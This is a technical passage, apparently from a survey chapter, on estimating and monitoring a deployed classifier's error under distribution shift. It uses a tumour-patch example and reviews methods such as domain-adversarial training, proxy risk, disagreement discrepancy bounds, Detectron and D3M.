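A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier lets the last two steps happen in a single ordinary training update. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back (by −α in the 2014 version, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*). Suppose α is 1 and the gradients for one weight in the feature extractor are 0.5 from the label loss and 0.3 from the domain loss. The reversal reduces the combined gradient from 0.8 to 0.2, because a change to this weight that helps the label predictor would also help the domain classifier.

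If training succeeds, the label predictor is accurate on the labelled data and the domain classifier does no better than chance. The first two terms of the bound are then small for models that use these features, provided the domain classifier was strong enough to find any remaining difference between the domains.

For the tumour classifier, this automates the search for the kind of summary that importance weighting needed, one that keeps the shape of the cells and drops the stain. The stain makes it easy to tell the hospitals apart, so training pushes the feature extractor to discard it. But the objective doesn't include λ, so nothing in the training checks that the features keep what a model needs to classify the fifth hospital's patches.

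### Disagreement with a domain-invariant model

In *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020) train a checking model with domain-adversarial training and estimate the deployed model's error from how often the two models disagree on deployment inputs.

Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 30 of 100 deployment patches, the checking model is wrong on 10, and both are wrong on 6. With two classes, the models disagree wherever exactly one of them is wrong, which is 24 + 4 = 28 patches. The estimated error is therefore 28%, close to the true 30%. Of the 28 flagged patches, 24 are errors by the deployed model, and the check misses the 6 that both models get wrong. The estimate would be 20% if the deployed model were also wrong on all 10 of the checking model's errors, and 40% if it were wrong on none of them.

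Many different models can be accurate on the labelled data and have well-aligned features, and some of them share more of the deployed model's mistakes than others. Chuang and colleagues therefore look for the one that disagrees most. First they train an adapted model in the usual way. Then they continue training it to maximise

disagreement with the deployed model on deployment inputs − κ × (error on labelled data + α × distance between the two sets of features)

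where κ is the strength of the penalty. They use held-out data to check that the quantity in brackets stays below a fixed limit. The highest disagreement among models within that limit is the estimated error, which they call the proxy risk.

This estimate is provably off by no more than the highest deployment error of any model within the limit. If every such model errs on at most 8% of deployment inputs, the estimate is within 8 points of the truth. The method therefore assumes that low error on the labelled data and well-aligned features together ensure low error in deployment.

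When that assumption holds, this check can find mistakes that comparing ordinary models would miss. In the earlier example with a much darker stain, two ordinary models were wrong on the same half of the inputs and never disagreed. An adapted model that ignored the stain and used only cell shape would be right on every input, so it would disagree with the deployed model exactly where the deployed model is wrong.

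Chuang and colleagues tested the method on twelve pairs of digit datasets and six pairs from Office-31, which contains photographs of office objects from an online shop, a webcam and a digital camera. For models with ordinary training, the proxy risk was off by 7.3 points on average for digits and 3.4 for Office-31. An estimate based on the fall in average confidence was off by 40.6 and 10.6 points. The first two terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, used as an estimate, were off by 45.0 and 28.1 points.

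The results depend on the design of the checking model. When Chuang and colleagues added layers to the feature extractor, the adapted model's deployment error first fell and then rose. On digits blended with colour photographs, the error ended 19.8 points above its lowest value. A more flexible feature extractor has more ways to align the two datasets, including ways that match the wrong classes. Chuang and colleagues choose where to split the network by estimating each candidate's error with a second set of checking models, which requires no deployment labels. This method picked good designs in their tests, but it relies on the same assumption about the second set of models.

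Rosenfeld and Garg object that the method has many settings to tune and takes too much computation to scale to modern networks. They also show that the method's formula for encouraging disagreement can be a poor substitute for disagreement. Their alternative, disagreement discrepancy, trains a model to disagree without aligning features.

### Flagging errors by self-training

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), a different group from Mandoline's, base *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* on the observation that a checking model can expose an error without being right. If a photograph shows an object that was never in the training data, no model can name it. But several models may each guess something different, in which case most will disagree with the deployed model.

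Their method uses an ensemble, a group of models, and repeats these steps:

1. Train five models on the labelled data.
2. Take the majority vote of the five on each deployment input.
3. Flag every input where the vote differs from the deployed model's answer, and give it the majority answer as a temporary label, or pseudo-label.
4. Train the ensemble again, this time including the flagged inputs with their pseudo-labels at a tenth of the normal weight, and return to step 2.

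After five rounds, the flagged inputs are the predicted errors, and the share of inputs left unflagged is the estimated accuracy. Training on pseudo-labels keeps the ensemble disagreeing with the deployed model on inputs it has already flagged. When some pseudo-labels are correct, they can also make the ensemble more accurate, so it finds more errors in the next round.

The ensemble has two versions. One trains models from different random starts, without domain alignment. The other uses domain-adversarial training and takes a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data.

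Chen and colleagues prove that the method works if the ensemble meets three conditions:

- It is usually right where the deployed model is right.
- It mostly disagrees with the deployed model on inputs already flagged.
- On the errors not yet flagged, its models are either right or disagree with one another.

Whether these conditions hold depends on the type of shift. In the darker-stain example, an ensemble of ordinary models would agree with the deployed model on every wrong answer. It would flag nothing in the first round, so there would be no pseudo-labels for training the ensemble in later rounds.

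The guarantee is also weak at realistic values. On one pair of digit datasets, Chen and colleagues found that the ensemble was wrong on 3.4% of the inputs that the deployed model got right, and that the ensemble's models disagreed with one another on 27% of the difficult errors the ensemble had not yet flagged. At these rates, the theorem can't guarantee an estimate closer than about 16 percentage points for a model that is wrong half the time. The actual estimates were much more accurate, and Chen and colleagues describe the theorem as a worst case.

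They tested the method on 59 pairs of datasets. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for deployed models with a standard design.

| Deployment data | Average confidence | Proxy risk | Self-training, random starts | Self-training, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40.4 | 8.5 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office objects | 5.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 35.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
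| Camera-trap animals | 38.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Product reviews | 29.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

The aligned version did best everywhere except on the camera-trap photographs, where the mix of animals in deployment differed from the mix in training. On those photographs, the version without alignment came closest. Chen and colleagues attribute proxy risk's poor result there to alignment, which fails when the class proportions differ. They conclude a team needs some prior knowledge of its data to choose between the two versions. The comparison predates ATC, so it doesn't show whether training all these models beats a simple confidence threshold.

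The method is less reliable at finding individual errors. On product reviews, the aligned version's accuracy estimate was off by 1.8 points, but its F1 score for finding errors was 0.43. When the number of flags is close to the number of errors, F1 is roughly the share of flags that are correct. So the deployed model had probably classified more than half of the flagged reviews correctly, and these false flags offset the missed errors in the accuracy estimate. On digits, the same version had an F1 score of 0.88.

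F1 scores are hard to compare between datasets because they rise with the error rate. Flagging every input scores 0.75 if the model is wrong on 60% of them, but only 0.18 if it is wrong on 10%. Scores for the same method also vary between tests. Chuang and colleagues reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 for proxy risk on two pairs of office-object datasets. When Chen and colleagues ran it on all six pairs with a different network, it averaged 0.61.

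Both methods need the labelled training data after the model is deployed, and they require more training for each new batch of deployment inputs. Nguyen and colleagues note that keeping sensitive training data available indefinitely may break privacy rules, and they designed their monitor, D3M, to work without that data after deployment.

### How alignment can hide a failure

The camera-trap result is an example of a general problem. Suppose half of the evaluation patches contain tumour, but 90% of the deployment patches do. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both settings, any classifier that uses them must answer yes equally often in both. Call that rate r. The evaluation error is at least |r − 50%| and the deployment error is at least |r − 90%|, so

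evaluation error + deployment error ≥ |r − 50%| + |r − 90%| ≥ 40 points

A classifier that is perfect on the evaluation data has r = 50%, so in deployment it misses at least 40 tumour patches out of every 100 patches. Alignment causes these misses, so better alignment can't prevent them.

An aligned checking model can then overestimate or underestimate the deployed model's error. If the deployed model is right on every patch, the two models disagree on at least 40% of them, and the team gets a false alarm. If the deployed model answers yes to the same 50 patches as the checking model and misses the same 40, the two never disagree, so the estimated error is 0% while the true error is 40%.

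In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a more general version that covers imperfect alignment. Their lower bound on the sum of the two errors grows with the difference in class proportions and shrinks as the two domains' features become easier to tell apart. For class proportions of 50% and 90% with perfect alignment, the bound is only about 7 points, much less than the direct calculation gives, and they note that it isn't always the tightest. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls methods that learn invariant features while minimising evaluation error "fundamentally flawed" when the class proportions differ.

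Equal class proportions don't make alignment safe either. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, evaluation inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the answer is yes above −0.5. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the answer is yes below 1.5. The rule "yes between −0.5 and 1.5" is always right in both settings, so λ is zero.

Suppose the feature extractor now adds 1 to the evaluation inputs and subtracts 1 from the deployment inputs. Both sets are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so no domain classifier can separate them. But the correct label is yes for the upper half of the evaluation inputs and the lower half of the deployment inputs, so a classifier that is perfect on the evaluation data is wrong on every deployment input. Alignment reduced D to zero but raised λ from 0 to 100%, and a team without deployment labels would see only the fall in D.

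A milder version of this can occur in real training runs. Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks on four pairs of digit datasets with different class proportions. Accuracy on the new digits rose quickly for about the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the labelled training digits kept rising. A team that watched only the labelled data would have kept training. In Chuang and colleagues' experiments, proxy risk closely followed the true deployment error during training, so it might help a team decide when to stop, as long as the checking models used to compute it are accurate.

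One response is to require less alignment. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) lets the proportions of the features differ, as long as the deployment features stay within the range the evaluation features cover. In the tumour example, a classifier could then label 50% of evaluation patches and 90% of deployment patches as tumour. This removes the forced errors, but it doesn't stop the feature extractor from matching tumour in one hospital with healthy tissue in another.

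### Assumptions that are not enough

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked which assumptions would guarantee success for any algorithm that has labelled evaluation data and unlabelled deployment data. They considered three: the two sets of inputs are similar (D is small), a single model does well in both settings (λ is small), and covariate shift holds. By the earlier bound, the first two together are enough, and the paper proves that covariate shift can't replace either.

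The first case combines similar inputs with covariate shift. In a version of their example, inputs are positions on a line numbered from 1 to 1,000. Evaluation uses the odd positions, where the correct answer is always no, and deployment uses the even positions, where it is always yes. Each model in H has a cutoff and predicts yes below it and no above it. Covariate shift holds because the correct answer at each position stays the same. The inputs are also very similar, since the shares of evaluation and deployment inputs in any stretch of the line differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a model that fits the evaluation data predicts no everywhere, so it is always wrong in deployment.

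*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* points out that the example's result would still hold if the two sets overlapped because each missing position had a tiny probability. A team would then almost never see the rare examples that could correct the model.

Now suppose λ is small and the drift is covariate shift. The evaluation data contain only inputs of type A, for which the answer is always yes, and deployment contains only type B. One model answers yes to everything, and another answers yes to A and no to B. Both are perfect on the evaluation data, and either could be perfect in deployment, depending on whether the correct answer for B is yes or no. The unlabelled data can't show which it is, so any algorithm must be wrong on at least half of the deployment inputs in one of these two cases.

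The paper has a similar result for reweighting. It describes two tasks whose available data look the same. Reweighting the labelled examples to match deployment greatly improves the model in one task and makes it much worse in the other.

These theorems apply to checking models because a checking model is an adapted model. A method that reliably produced accurate checking models would also solve domain adaptation, and the team could deploy the checking model instead. Checking a model can be a little easier than replacing it, since a group of inaccurate models can still expose an error by disagreeing. Chen and colleagues found that their ensembles worked well on some datasets where the ensembles were less accurate than the deployed model.

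Worst-case results may be too pessimistic about ordinary data, where correct answers don't alternate from one position to the next. But *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. It also proves that unlabelled deployment inputs can help, by describing settings where they can make up most of those examples. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) replaces the worst case with an average over possible tasks, each made up of two input distributions and a labelling rule. The difficulty then depends on how likely each task is, and in practice someone has to judge that.

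### Adaptation on realistic shifts

Whether adaptation usually works is therefore partly an empirical question. In a 2021 study, Sagawa and colleagues added unlabelled data to WILDS and used it to compare ordinary training with several kinds of adaptation, including methods that align features, train on a model's own pseudo-labels, or learn from unlabelled inputs before seeing any labels. They concluded that the adaptation methods had limited success on WILDS.

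The tumour classifier was one of the cases where unlabelled data helped. The version that reached 91.4% accuracy in the fifth hospital did so by learning from unlabelled patches first. But it was not trained to make the hospitals' features indistinguishable, so its success is not evidence that alignment works.

The same experiment shows how accurate a checking model has to be. Suppose the team had deployed the plain model, which misclassifies 29.2% of the fifth hospital's patches, and checked it with the 91.4% model, which misclassifies 8.6%. The two would disagree on between 20.6% and 37.8% of patches. Even the lowest figure is about three times the 6.8% error measured in the original hospitals, so the team would have had good reason to investigate. If the checking model were only as accurate as the plain one, disagreement could be anywhere from 0% to 58.4%. Without labels from the fifth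 hospital, the team could not have known which of these checking models it had.

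## Searching for models that disagree

A team that can't tell whether a checking model is accurate can look for the worst case instead. It searches the models that fit the labelled evaluation data for one that disagrees with the deployed model on as many deployment inputs as possible. If even that model agrees with the deployed one on almost every input, the deployed model could be wrong on only a few. If it disagrees on half of the inputs, the labelled data aren't enough to determine how to classify that half.

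Chuang and colleagues compute their proxy risk by searching models with aligned features for one that disagrees with the deployed model. Later methods drop the alignment requirement. Rosenfeld and Garg use the disagreement to calculate an upper bound on the deployed model's error, while the monitors Detectron and D3M use it as the test for raising an alarm.

### A bound from one critic

Rosenfeld and Garg call the second model a critic. For a deployed model h and a critic c, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

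Δ(h, c) = (share of deployment inputs on which h and c disagree) − (share of evaluation inputs on which they disagree)

Write y\* for the rule that gives the correct answer to every input. Disagreeing with y\* is the same as being wrong, so Δ(h, y\*) is exactly the rise in h's error:

deployment error of h = evaluation error of h + Δ(h, y\*)

Nobody can calculate Δ(h, y\*) without deployment labels, but a team can train a critic to make Δ(h, c) as large as possible. If Δ(h, y\*) ≤ Δ(h, c), then

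deployment error of h ≤ evaluation error of h + Δ(h, c) + √[(n_e + 4n_d) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_e · n_d)]

The square-root term accounts for sampling error. It depends on the number of labelled evaluation examples n_e, the number of deployment inputs n_d, and the accepted probability δ that the bound fails. With δ at 1%, the term adds 10.7 percentage points when n_e and n_d are both 1,000, and 3.4 when both are 10,000.

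In the A/B example, the best critic disagrees with the deployed model only on type B. The two disagree on 70% of deployment inputs and 50% of evaluation inputs, so the discrepancy is 20 points and the bound, before sampling error, is 15% + 20% = 35%. Ben-David and colleagues' bound was 67% under covariate shift. The difference is λ, the error of the best single model, which the new bound replaces with an assumption.

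The search can also expose failures that ordinary models share. In the example with a much darker stain, a critic that uses only cell shape disagrees with the deployed model on 50% of deployment inputs and 4% of evaluation inputs. Adding this 46-point discrepancy to the evaluation error of 4% gives 50%, the true deployment error. But other critics have larger discrepancies. One that gives the stain negative weight reaches 72 points, which raises the bound to 76%. This bound is valid but far above the true error.

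### What "almost" means

The bound assumes, without proof, that the deployed model disagrees with the correct answers no more than it does with the critic, so that Δ(h, y\*) ≤ Δ(h, c). Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound. The bound is therefore only as credible as the reasons for the assumption.

Their main reason is that the critic is trained specifically to disagree with the deployed model, while the correct answers don't depend on that model's predictions. Their critics are linear functions of the features or raw class scores that the deployed network computes. They cite evidence that such simple models can be accurate after a shift, so a linear critic should be able to approximate the correct rule. Allowing a wider range of critics makes the assumption more likely to hold but loosens the bound.

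Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that the assumption would be less reliable after domain-adversarial training. Any critic can serve as a domain classifier that labels an input "evaluation" when the critic agrees with the deployed model and "deployment" when it disagrees. On an equal mix of evaluation and deployment inputs, a critic with discrepancy Δ gives a classifier with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. If alignment has kept every domain classifier's accuracy to at most 52%, no critic can have a discrepancy above 4 points, however many mistakes the deployed model makes. In the earlier example where alignment matched "yes" inputs in one setting with "no" inputs in the other, the bound would be 0% and the true error 100%.

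They tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including the tumour patches. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true error on average, and how often it was at least as high as the true error.

| Estimate | Average miss, ordinary and other non-adversarial training | High enough | Average miss, domain-adversarial training | High enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 10.8 points | 2% |
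| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 | 18% |
| Bound, critic uses features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Bound, critic uses raw scores | 15.0 | 99% | 9.4 | 75% |
| The same, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 6.4 | 42% |

ATC was closer on average than the full bound, but it underestimated the error in 70% of the cases without adversarial training, by an average of 8.4 points. A team deciding whether a model is safe to keep running may prefer an estimate that is 15 points off but almost never too low. Some of the bound's looseness comes from a few small test sets. The smallest had 68 images, and at that size the sampling term alone is at least 18 points.

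Rosenfeld and Garg also tried adding a safety margin to the other methods, choosing its size on all but one dataset and testing it on the one left out. The adjusted estimates still fell somewhat short of the intended reliability and were less accurate than the bound.

Restricting the critic tightens the bound, but too much restriction makes the bound invalid. In their experiments, Rosenfeld and Garg found that critics with too few features learned noticeably more slowly. They turned this into a score that roughly tracks how tight the bound is and can be calculated without labels. They call the score imperfect, but it gives some warning that the critic is too restricted.

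### Training losses that miss disagreement

A critic learns by gradient descent, which requires a loss that changes smoothly. The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so every method trains on a smooth substitute. The usual loss for training the critic to agree with the deployed model on evaluation inputs is cross-entropy, −log s, where s is the probability the critic gives to the deployed model's answer. No loss has become standard for training it to disagree on deployment inputs.

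Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the losses used by Rosenfeld and Garg and by Detectron can both fail when there are more than two classes. The best critic would contradict the deployed model on inputs that are twice as common in deployment as in evaluation, because doing so adds twice as much to deployment disagreement as to evaluation disagreement.

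Detectron's loss averages −log of the critic's probability over all the other classes, which rewards spreading probability evenly among them. With five classes, and equal weight on agreement and disagreement, the total loss for these inputs is lowest when the critic gives 1/3 to the deployed model's answer and 1/6 to each of the other four. The critic then puts two thirds of its probability on other classes, but its most probable answer is still the deployed model's, so it doesn't disagree.

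With five classes, this mistake occurs with Detectron's loss for inputs that are between 25% and 100% as common in evaluation as in deployment, and with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss for inputs that are between 62.5% and 100% as common. The trained critic then doesn't reach the largest possible discrepancy, and the bound can be lower than the true error. Marchant and colleagues find the same flaw in a 2025 method by Mishra and Liu that discounts disagreement where the two sets of inputs overlap. With two classes, Detectron's loss and Rosenfeld and Garg's loss don't have this problem, so it doesn't affect the tumour classifier.

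The replacement loss is −log(1 − s). It penalises the critic for giving probability to the deployed model's answer, regardless of how the rest is divided. In a rerun of the earlier experiments on 130 combinations of models and shifts, the new loss produced a larger discrepancy than the old one almost 80% of the time. The resulting bounds failed less often than the old ones for most values of δ, but when δ was small, both failed more often than δ allows. The experiments included models trained with domain-adversarial methods, which may explain some of these failures.

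Marchant and colleagues also altered deployment images to push the true error above the bound. The new loss gave a larger discrepancy than both earlier losses in 87.5% of cases when no images were altered and in all cases when half were altered.

The paper states that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough critic, minimising the new loss always gives the largest discrepancy. The same five-class example shows that this doesn't hold for more than two classes. The new loss is lowest at s = 1/3, however the critic divides the other two thirds. Putting the two thirds on one class produces a disagreement, but giving 1/6 to each of the other four classes produces an agreement with the same loss. The derivation assumes that an answer with a probability below one half can't be the most probable, which is true only with two classes. The new loss still removes the reward for spreading probability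 evenly, which may be why it does better in practice.

### Detectron

Tom Ginsberg, Zhongyuan Liang and Rahul Krishnan introduced Detectron in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2023). Detectron trains critics to predict the correct labels on the training data and to disagree with the deployed model on a small batch of deployment inputs.

The weight on disagreement is about 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. At that weight, disagreeing with the deployed model on the entire batch counts about as much as predicting one more training example correctly. Training therefore favors disagreement only where it doesn't conflict with fitting the training data.

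Critics usually disagree with the deployed model on some inputs even when the input distribution hasn't changed, so Detectron needs a baseline. It runs the same search on batches of held-out evaluation inputs and raises an alarm if the disagreement on deployment inputs is significantly higher. Suppose critics disagree with the deployed model on at most 4 of 20 evaluation inputs in 95% of batches. If they disagree with it on 9 of 20 deployment inputs, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level.

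The better training loss helps here too. Marchant and colleagues used Detectron on heart disease records with five levels of severity. For batches of 10 patients, the test ranked a shifted batch above an unshifted one 82% of the time with the original loss and 91% with the new one. For batches of 50, the test was almost perfect with either loss.

Detectron has to keep the training data and train new critics for every batch of deployment inputs. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that calibrating Detectron for the tumour classifier takes over 90% as much computation as training the classifier.

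### How D3M replaces the search

D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) uses random draws instead of searching for a critic. After deployment, it needs no training data and trains no new models.

In the training stage, the team gives the network a Bayesian last layer. For each input, this layer produces a mean and a spread for every class's raw score, instead of a single score. The team then draws many sets of scores, converts each set to probabilities and averages them to get the model's probabilities. The model predicts the most probable class. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, this layer lowered accuracy by at most 2 points compared with an ordinary one.

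The calibration stage uses held-out evaluation inputs and ignores their labels:

1. Draw a batch of inputs of the size that the monitor will use in deployment.
2. For each input, draw one set of raw scores, convert it to probabilities, and pick a class at random according to those probabilities. Together, these classes stand in for the answers of one alternative model.
3. Repeat step 2 to get 5,000 alternative sets of answers, and record the highest share of the batch on which any of them contradicts the deployed model.
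4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with 1,000 batches. For a 10% false alarm rate, set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the recorded shares.

In deployment, the monitor runs steps 1 to 3 on a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the highest disagreement reaches the threshold. For the tumour classifier, calibration takes about 6% as much computation as training.

The random choice of class in step 2 is essential. Without it, the alternatives were so similar to the deployed model that they disagreed with it on at most about 5% of inputs, whether evaluation inputs or harmful deployment inputs. Choosing the class at random raised disagreement to between 30% and 50% on evaluation inputs, and it was often 5 to 10 percentage points higher on the harmful ones.

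But this step also changes what D3M measures. The draws for different inputs are independent, and the chance that a drawn class contradicts the deployed model is 1 minus the model's confidence in its answer, at the sampling temperature that Nguyen and colleagues used for everything except the tumour patches. So D3M's result depends on the deployment inputs only through the model's confidence on each one. The paper doesn't state this, but it follows from the procedure.

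For example, suppose the model is 80% confident on each of 50 evaluation inputs. A typical draw contradicts it on about 10 of them, and the highest count among 5,000 draws is usually 21 or 22. The threshold is then 23. If confidence falls to 70% in deployment, the highest count is usually 27 or 28, so an alarm is almost certain.

D3M as described is therefore close to a test for a fall in confidence, and it shares the weakness of other confidence-based methods. In the darker-stain example, the model's average confidence rose as its accuracy fell. A critic trained to disagree could find that failure, but D3M's random draws would contradict the model less often than before.

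### Detection rates with small batches

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts that lowered accuracy. They applied the heart disease model to data from hospitals in other places, the tumour classifier to data from the fifth hospital, and a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs to CIFAR-10.1, a new set collected to resemble the original. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm at the 10% level and, for D3M, the standard deviation across ten training runs.

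| Deployment batch | D3M | Detectron | Domain classifier | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 10 patients | 38% ± 19 | 24% | 15% | 13% |
| Heart disease, 20 patients | 25% ± 28 | 57% | 51% | 32% |
| Heart disease, 50 patients | 69% ± 33 | 82% | 98% | 64% |
| New photographs, 10 | 40% ± 10 | 37% | 3% | 33% |
| New photographs, 20 | 45% ± 10 | 54% | 4% | 52% |
| New photographs, 50 | 74% ± 12 | 83% | 4% | 68% |
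| Tumour patches, 10 | 89% ± 20 | 97% | 11% | 14% |
| Tumour patches, 20 | 93% ± 5 | 100% | 59% | 26% |
| Tumour patches, 50 | 99% ± 2 | 96% | 59% | 82% |

The new photographs are the best argument for going beyond ordinary shift tests. They resemble the old ones so closely that the domain classifier detected almost nothing, yet the model's accuracy fell by 13 points. D3M and Detectron detected this shift fairly often, as did the deep ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks and tests whether their uncertainty has changed. D3M's detection rates were close to the ensemble's, as we would expect if D3M mainly responds to confidence.

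D3M was unreliable on heart disease. With 50 patients, it averaged 69%, against 98% for the domain classifier, and its standard deviation of 33 points means some training runs gave much worse monitors than others. It did worse with 20 patients than with 10. Its average reached 99% with 200 patients, but a hospital might take a long time to see that many.

The tumour model, which started from a network trained on ordinary photographs, lost only 5 points of accuracy in the fifth hospital, falling from 94% to about 89%. If a pathologist labelled 50 patches and raised an alarm at six or more errors, the false alarm rate would be just under 8%, but the test would detect the fall only about 48% of the time. D3M detected it 99% of the time without any labels, so it must have been responding to something other than the number of errors, presumably lower confidence on the new images. This works as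 long as that signal and the errors keep rising together.

The way Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings probably makes it look better than it would in deployment. For each dataset and batch size, they looked for settings that gave few false alarms and a high detection rate on the harmful shift itself. A team without deployment labels can't tune its monitor on the failure it wants to detect. They also reran training until they had ten runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on fresh evaluation data, and left out the other runs. A team could check the false alarm rate this way before release.

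### Drift and age in hospital records

The tests on the model that predicts death within fourteen days are closer to real monitoring. The data cover more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. Each patient has about 900 features, including laboratory results from their first 48 hours. D3M checks patients in batches of 200.

The evaluation over time used the harmless drift described earlier, in which patients' laboratory results, medicines and treatments changed between 2018 and 2021, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. D3M raised few alarms. Two other methods raised more. One was a maximum mean discrepancy test that learns its own kernel, and the other was a test based on how far inputs lie from the training data.

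For the age test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, then gradually raised the share of patients over 85 in the test batch from 0% to 100%. In the younger group, 0.8% died within fourteen days, compared with 7.8% in the older group. The model's performance fell as the share of older patients rose, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best of the other methods.

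The age test provides little evidence about whether D3M can separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, because all the methods detected the shift, including those that use only the inputs. The evidence for that ability comes from the test over time, where the correct result was no alarm. Stronger evidence would be D3M raising no alarm on a harmless shift that made the model less confident, or raising one on a harmful shift that made the model more confident.

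### What D3M's proofs establish

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised D3M that can search a whole set of models, H, for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. A model is eligible if its evaluation error is no higher than the deployed model's. The ideal monitor finds the highest disagreement of any eligible model on evaluation inputs and on deployment inputs, and raises an alarm if the deployment figure is significantly higher. The theory covers binary classification and assumes that one fixed rule in H gives the correct answers both before and after release, which excludes concept shift.

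The proofs depend on a disagreement condition, which holds when at least one eligible model disagrees with the deployed model more often in deployment than in evaluation. The paper calls any shift that meets this condition "deteriorating", so the proofs apply to actual model failure only if the condition matches a real rise in error.

It does in one direction. If the deployed model's error rises, the correct rule meets the condition, because it is itself an eligible model and disagrees with the deployed model exactly where the deployed model is wrong.

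Lemma A.1 is meant to supply the other direction, that the disagreement condition implies a real rise in error. In a version revised after the NeurIPS 2025 deadline, the lemma's sufficient condition is that some eligible model's disagreement with the deployed model has risen by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs and ε is the deployed model's evaluation error.

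No model can satisfy that requirement, although the paper doesn't notice it. Let S be the set of inputs on which the deployed model and the other model disagree. Neither model changes after release, so S doesn't change either, and the rise in disagreement is

q(S) − p(S) ≤ total variation distance ≤ κ < 2(κ + ε)

The first step holds because total variation distance is the largest such difference over all sets of inputs. The last step holds whenever κ is above zero. If κ is zero, the inputs haven't changed, so under the paper's assumptions the error can't have risen. In the A/B example, where κ is 20 points and ε is 15, the lemma requires a rise of 70 points, but the largest possible rise is 20. The lemma's proof uses the same cap of κ.

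A smaller threshold would not fix the lemma. Suppose a new scanner produces 20% of deployment patches and none of the evaluation patches, and the deployed model makes no errors on the evaluation data. A second model gives the same answers on all patches from the old scanners and the opposite answers on all patches from the new one. Disagreement between the two models is 20 percentage points higher in deployment than in evaluation, the most that κ allows. The deployed model's error is still 0% if it is right about the new patches, but has risen to 20% if the second model is right. The ideal monitor receives the same data in both cases and raises an alarm in both.

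The paper does prove a narrower guarantee. When no eligible model disagrees more in deployment than in evaluation, the false alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks as the training data grow. Under the paper's assumptions, such a shift can't be harmful, so any alarm would be false. But the guarantee doesn't cover harmless shifts where an eligible model does disagree more in deployment, which can happen with the new scanner even when the deployed model handles it correctly. For some of those shifts, the theorem about detecting "deteriorating" shifts implies that, given enough data, the ideal monitor will almost certainly raise a false alarm.

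Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that most shifts meet the disagreement condition when H is very flexible. The guarantee against false alarms therefore covers the fewest shifts for large neural networks.

The ideal monitor can also miss real harm, as the paper's Theorem A.6 shows. Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 5% of evaluation inputs and 8% of deployment inputs. Another model is wrong on a different 5% of evaluation inputs, but such inputs make up only 1% of deployment inputs. The two models disagree on 10% of evaluation inputs and 9% of deployment inputs. If no eligible model disagrees more than this one, the highest disagreement has fallen while the error has risen. In such cases the detection rate is at most roughly the false alarm rate. The paper recommends training a more accurate model before release, which leaves fewer eligible models that disagree with it on evaluation inputs.

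The assumption that one fixed rule gives the correct answer also matters. In the A/B example, the correct answer varies even among inputs of the same type, and no other model in H matches the deployed model's evaluation error of 15%. The deployed model is therefore the only eligible one, so no eligible model can disagree with it, and the ideal monitor fails to detect the rise in error to 17% under covariate shift. Nguyen and colleagues list noisy labels as a limitation of their theory.

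The working version of D3M is even further from the ideal. For each batch of evaluation inputs, Nguyen and colleagues took the set of random answers that disagreed most and checked the same draw on the labelled training data. It was right 65% of the time on heart disease and 55% on CIFAR-10, while the deployed models were right on 76% and 70% of held-out inputs, so these alternatives are probably not eligible. They compare D3M to a miscalibrated balance scale, whose bias should matter less because it affects both calibration and deployment.

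That argument supports the false alarm rate when the inputs haven't changed, and a team can check that rate on fresh evaluation data before release. It doesn't guarantee the rate under harmless drift. For that case, the paper's only evidence on how often D3M raises an alarm comes from one model's records between 2018 and 2021.

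## Which assumptions fail as deployment drifts

Every method so far relies on something staying the same after release: p(y|x) for importance weighting, the balance between high-confidence mistakes and low-confidence correct answers for ATC, and the rule that determines the correct answers for the disagreement searches. Whether these assumptions are reasonable depends on how deployments drift, and finding that out requires labelled data from before and after release.

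### Splitting a drop in performance

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a rise in error into a part caused by the inputs and a part caused by p(y|x). We can compare p(y|x) before and after release only for inputs that occur in both settings. They therefore define a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

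s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

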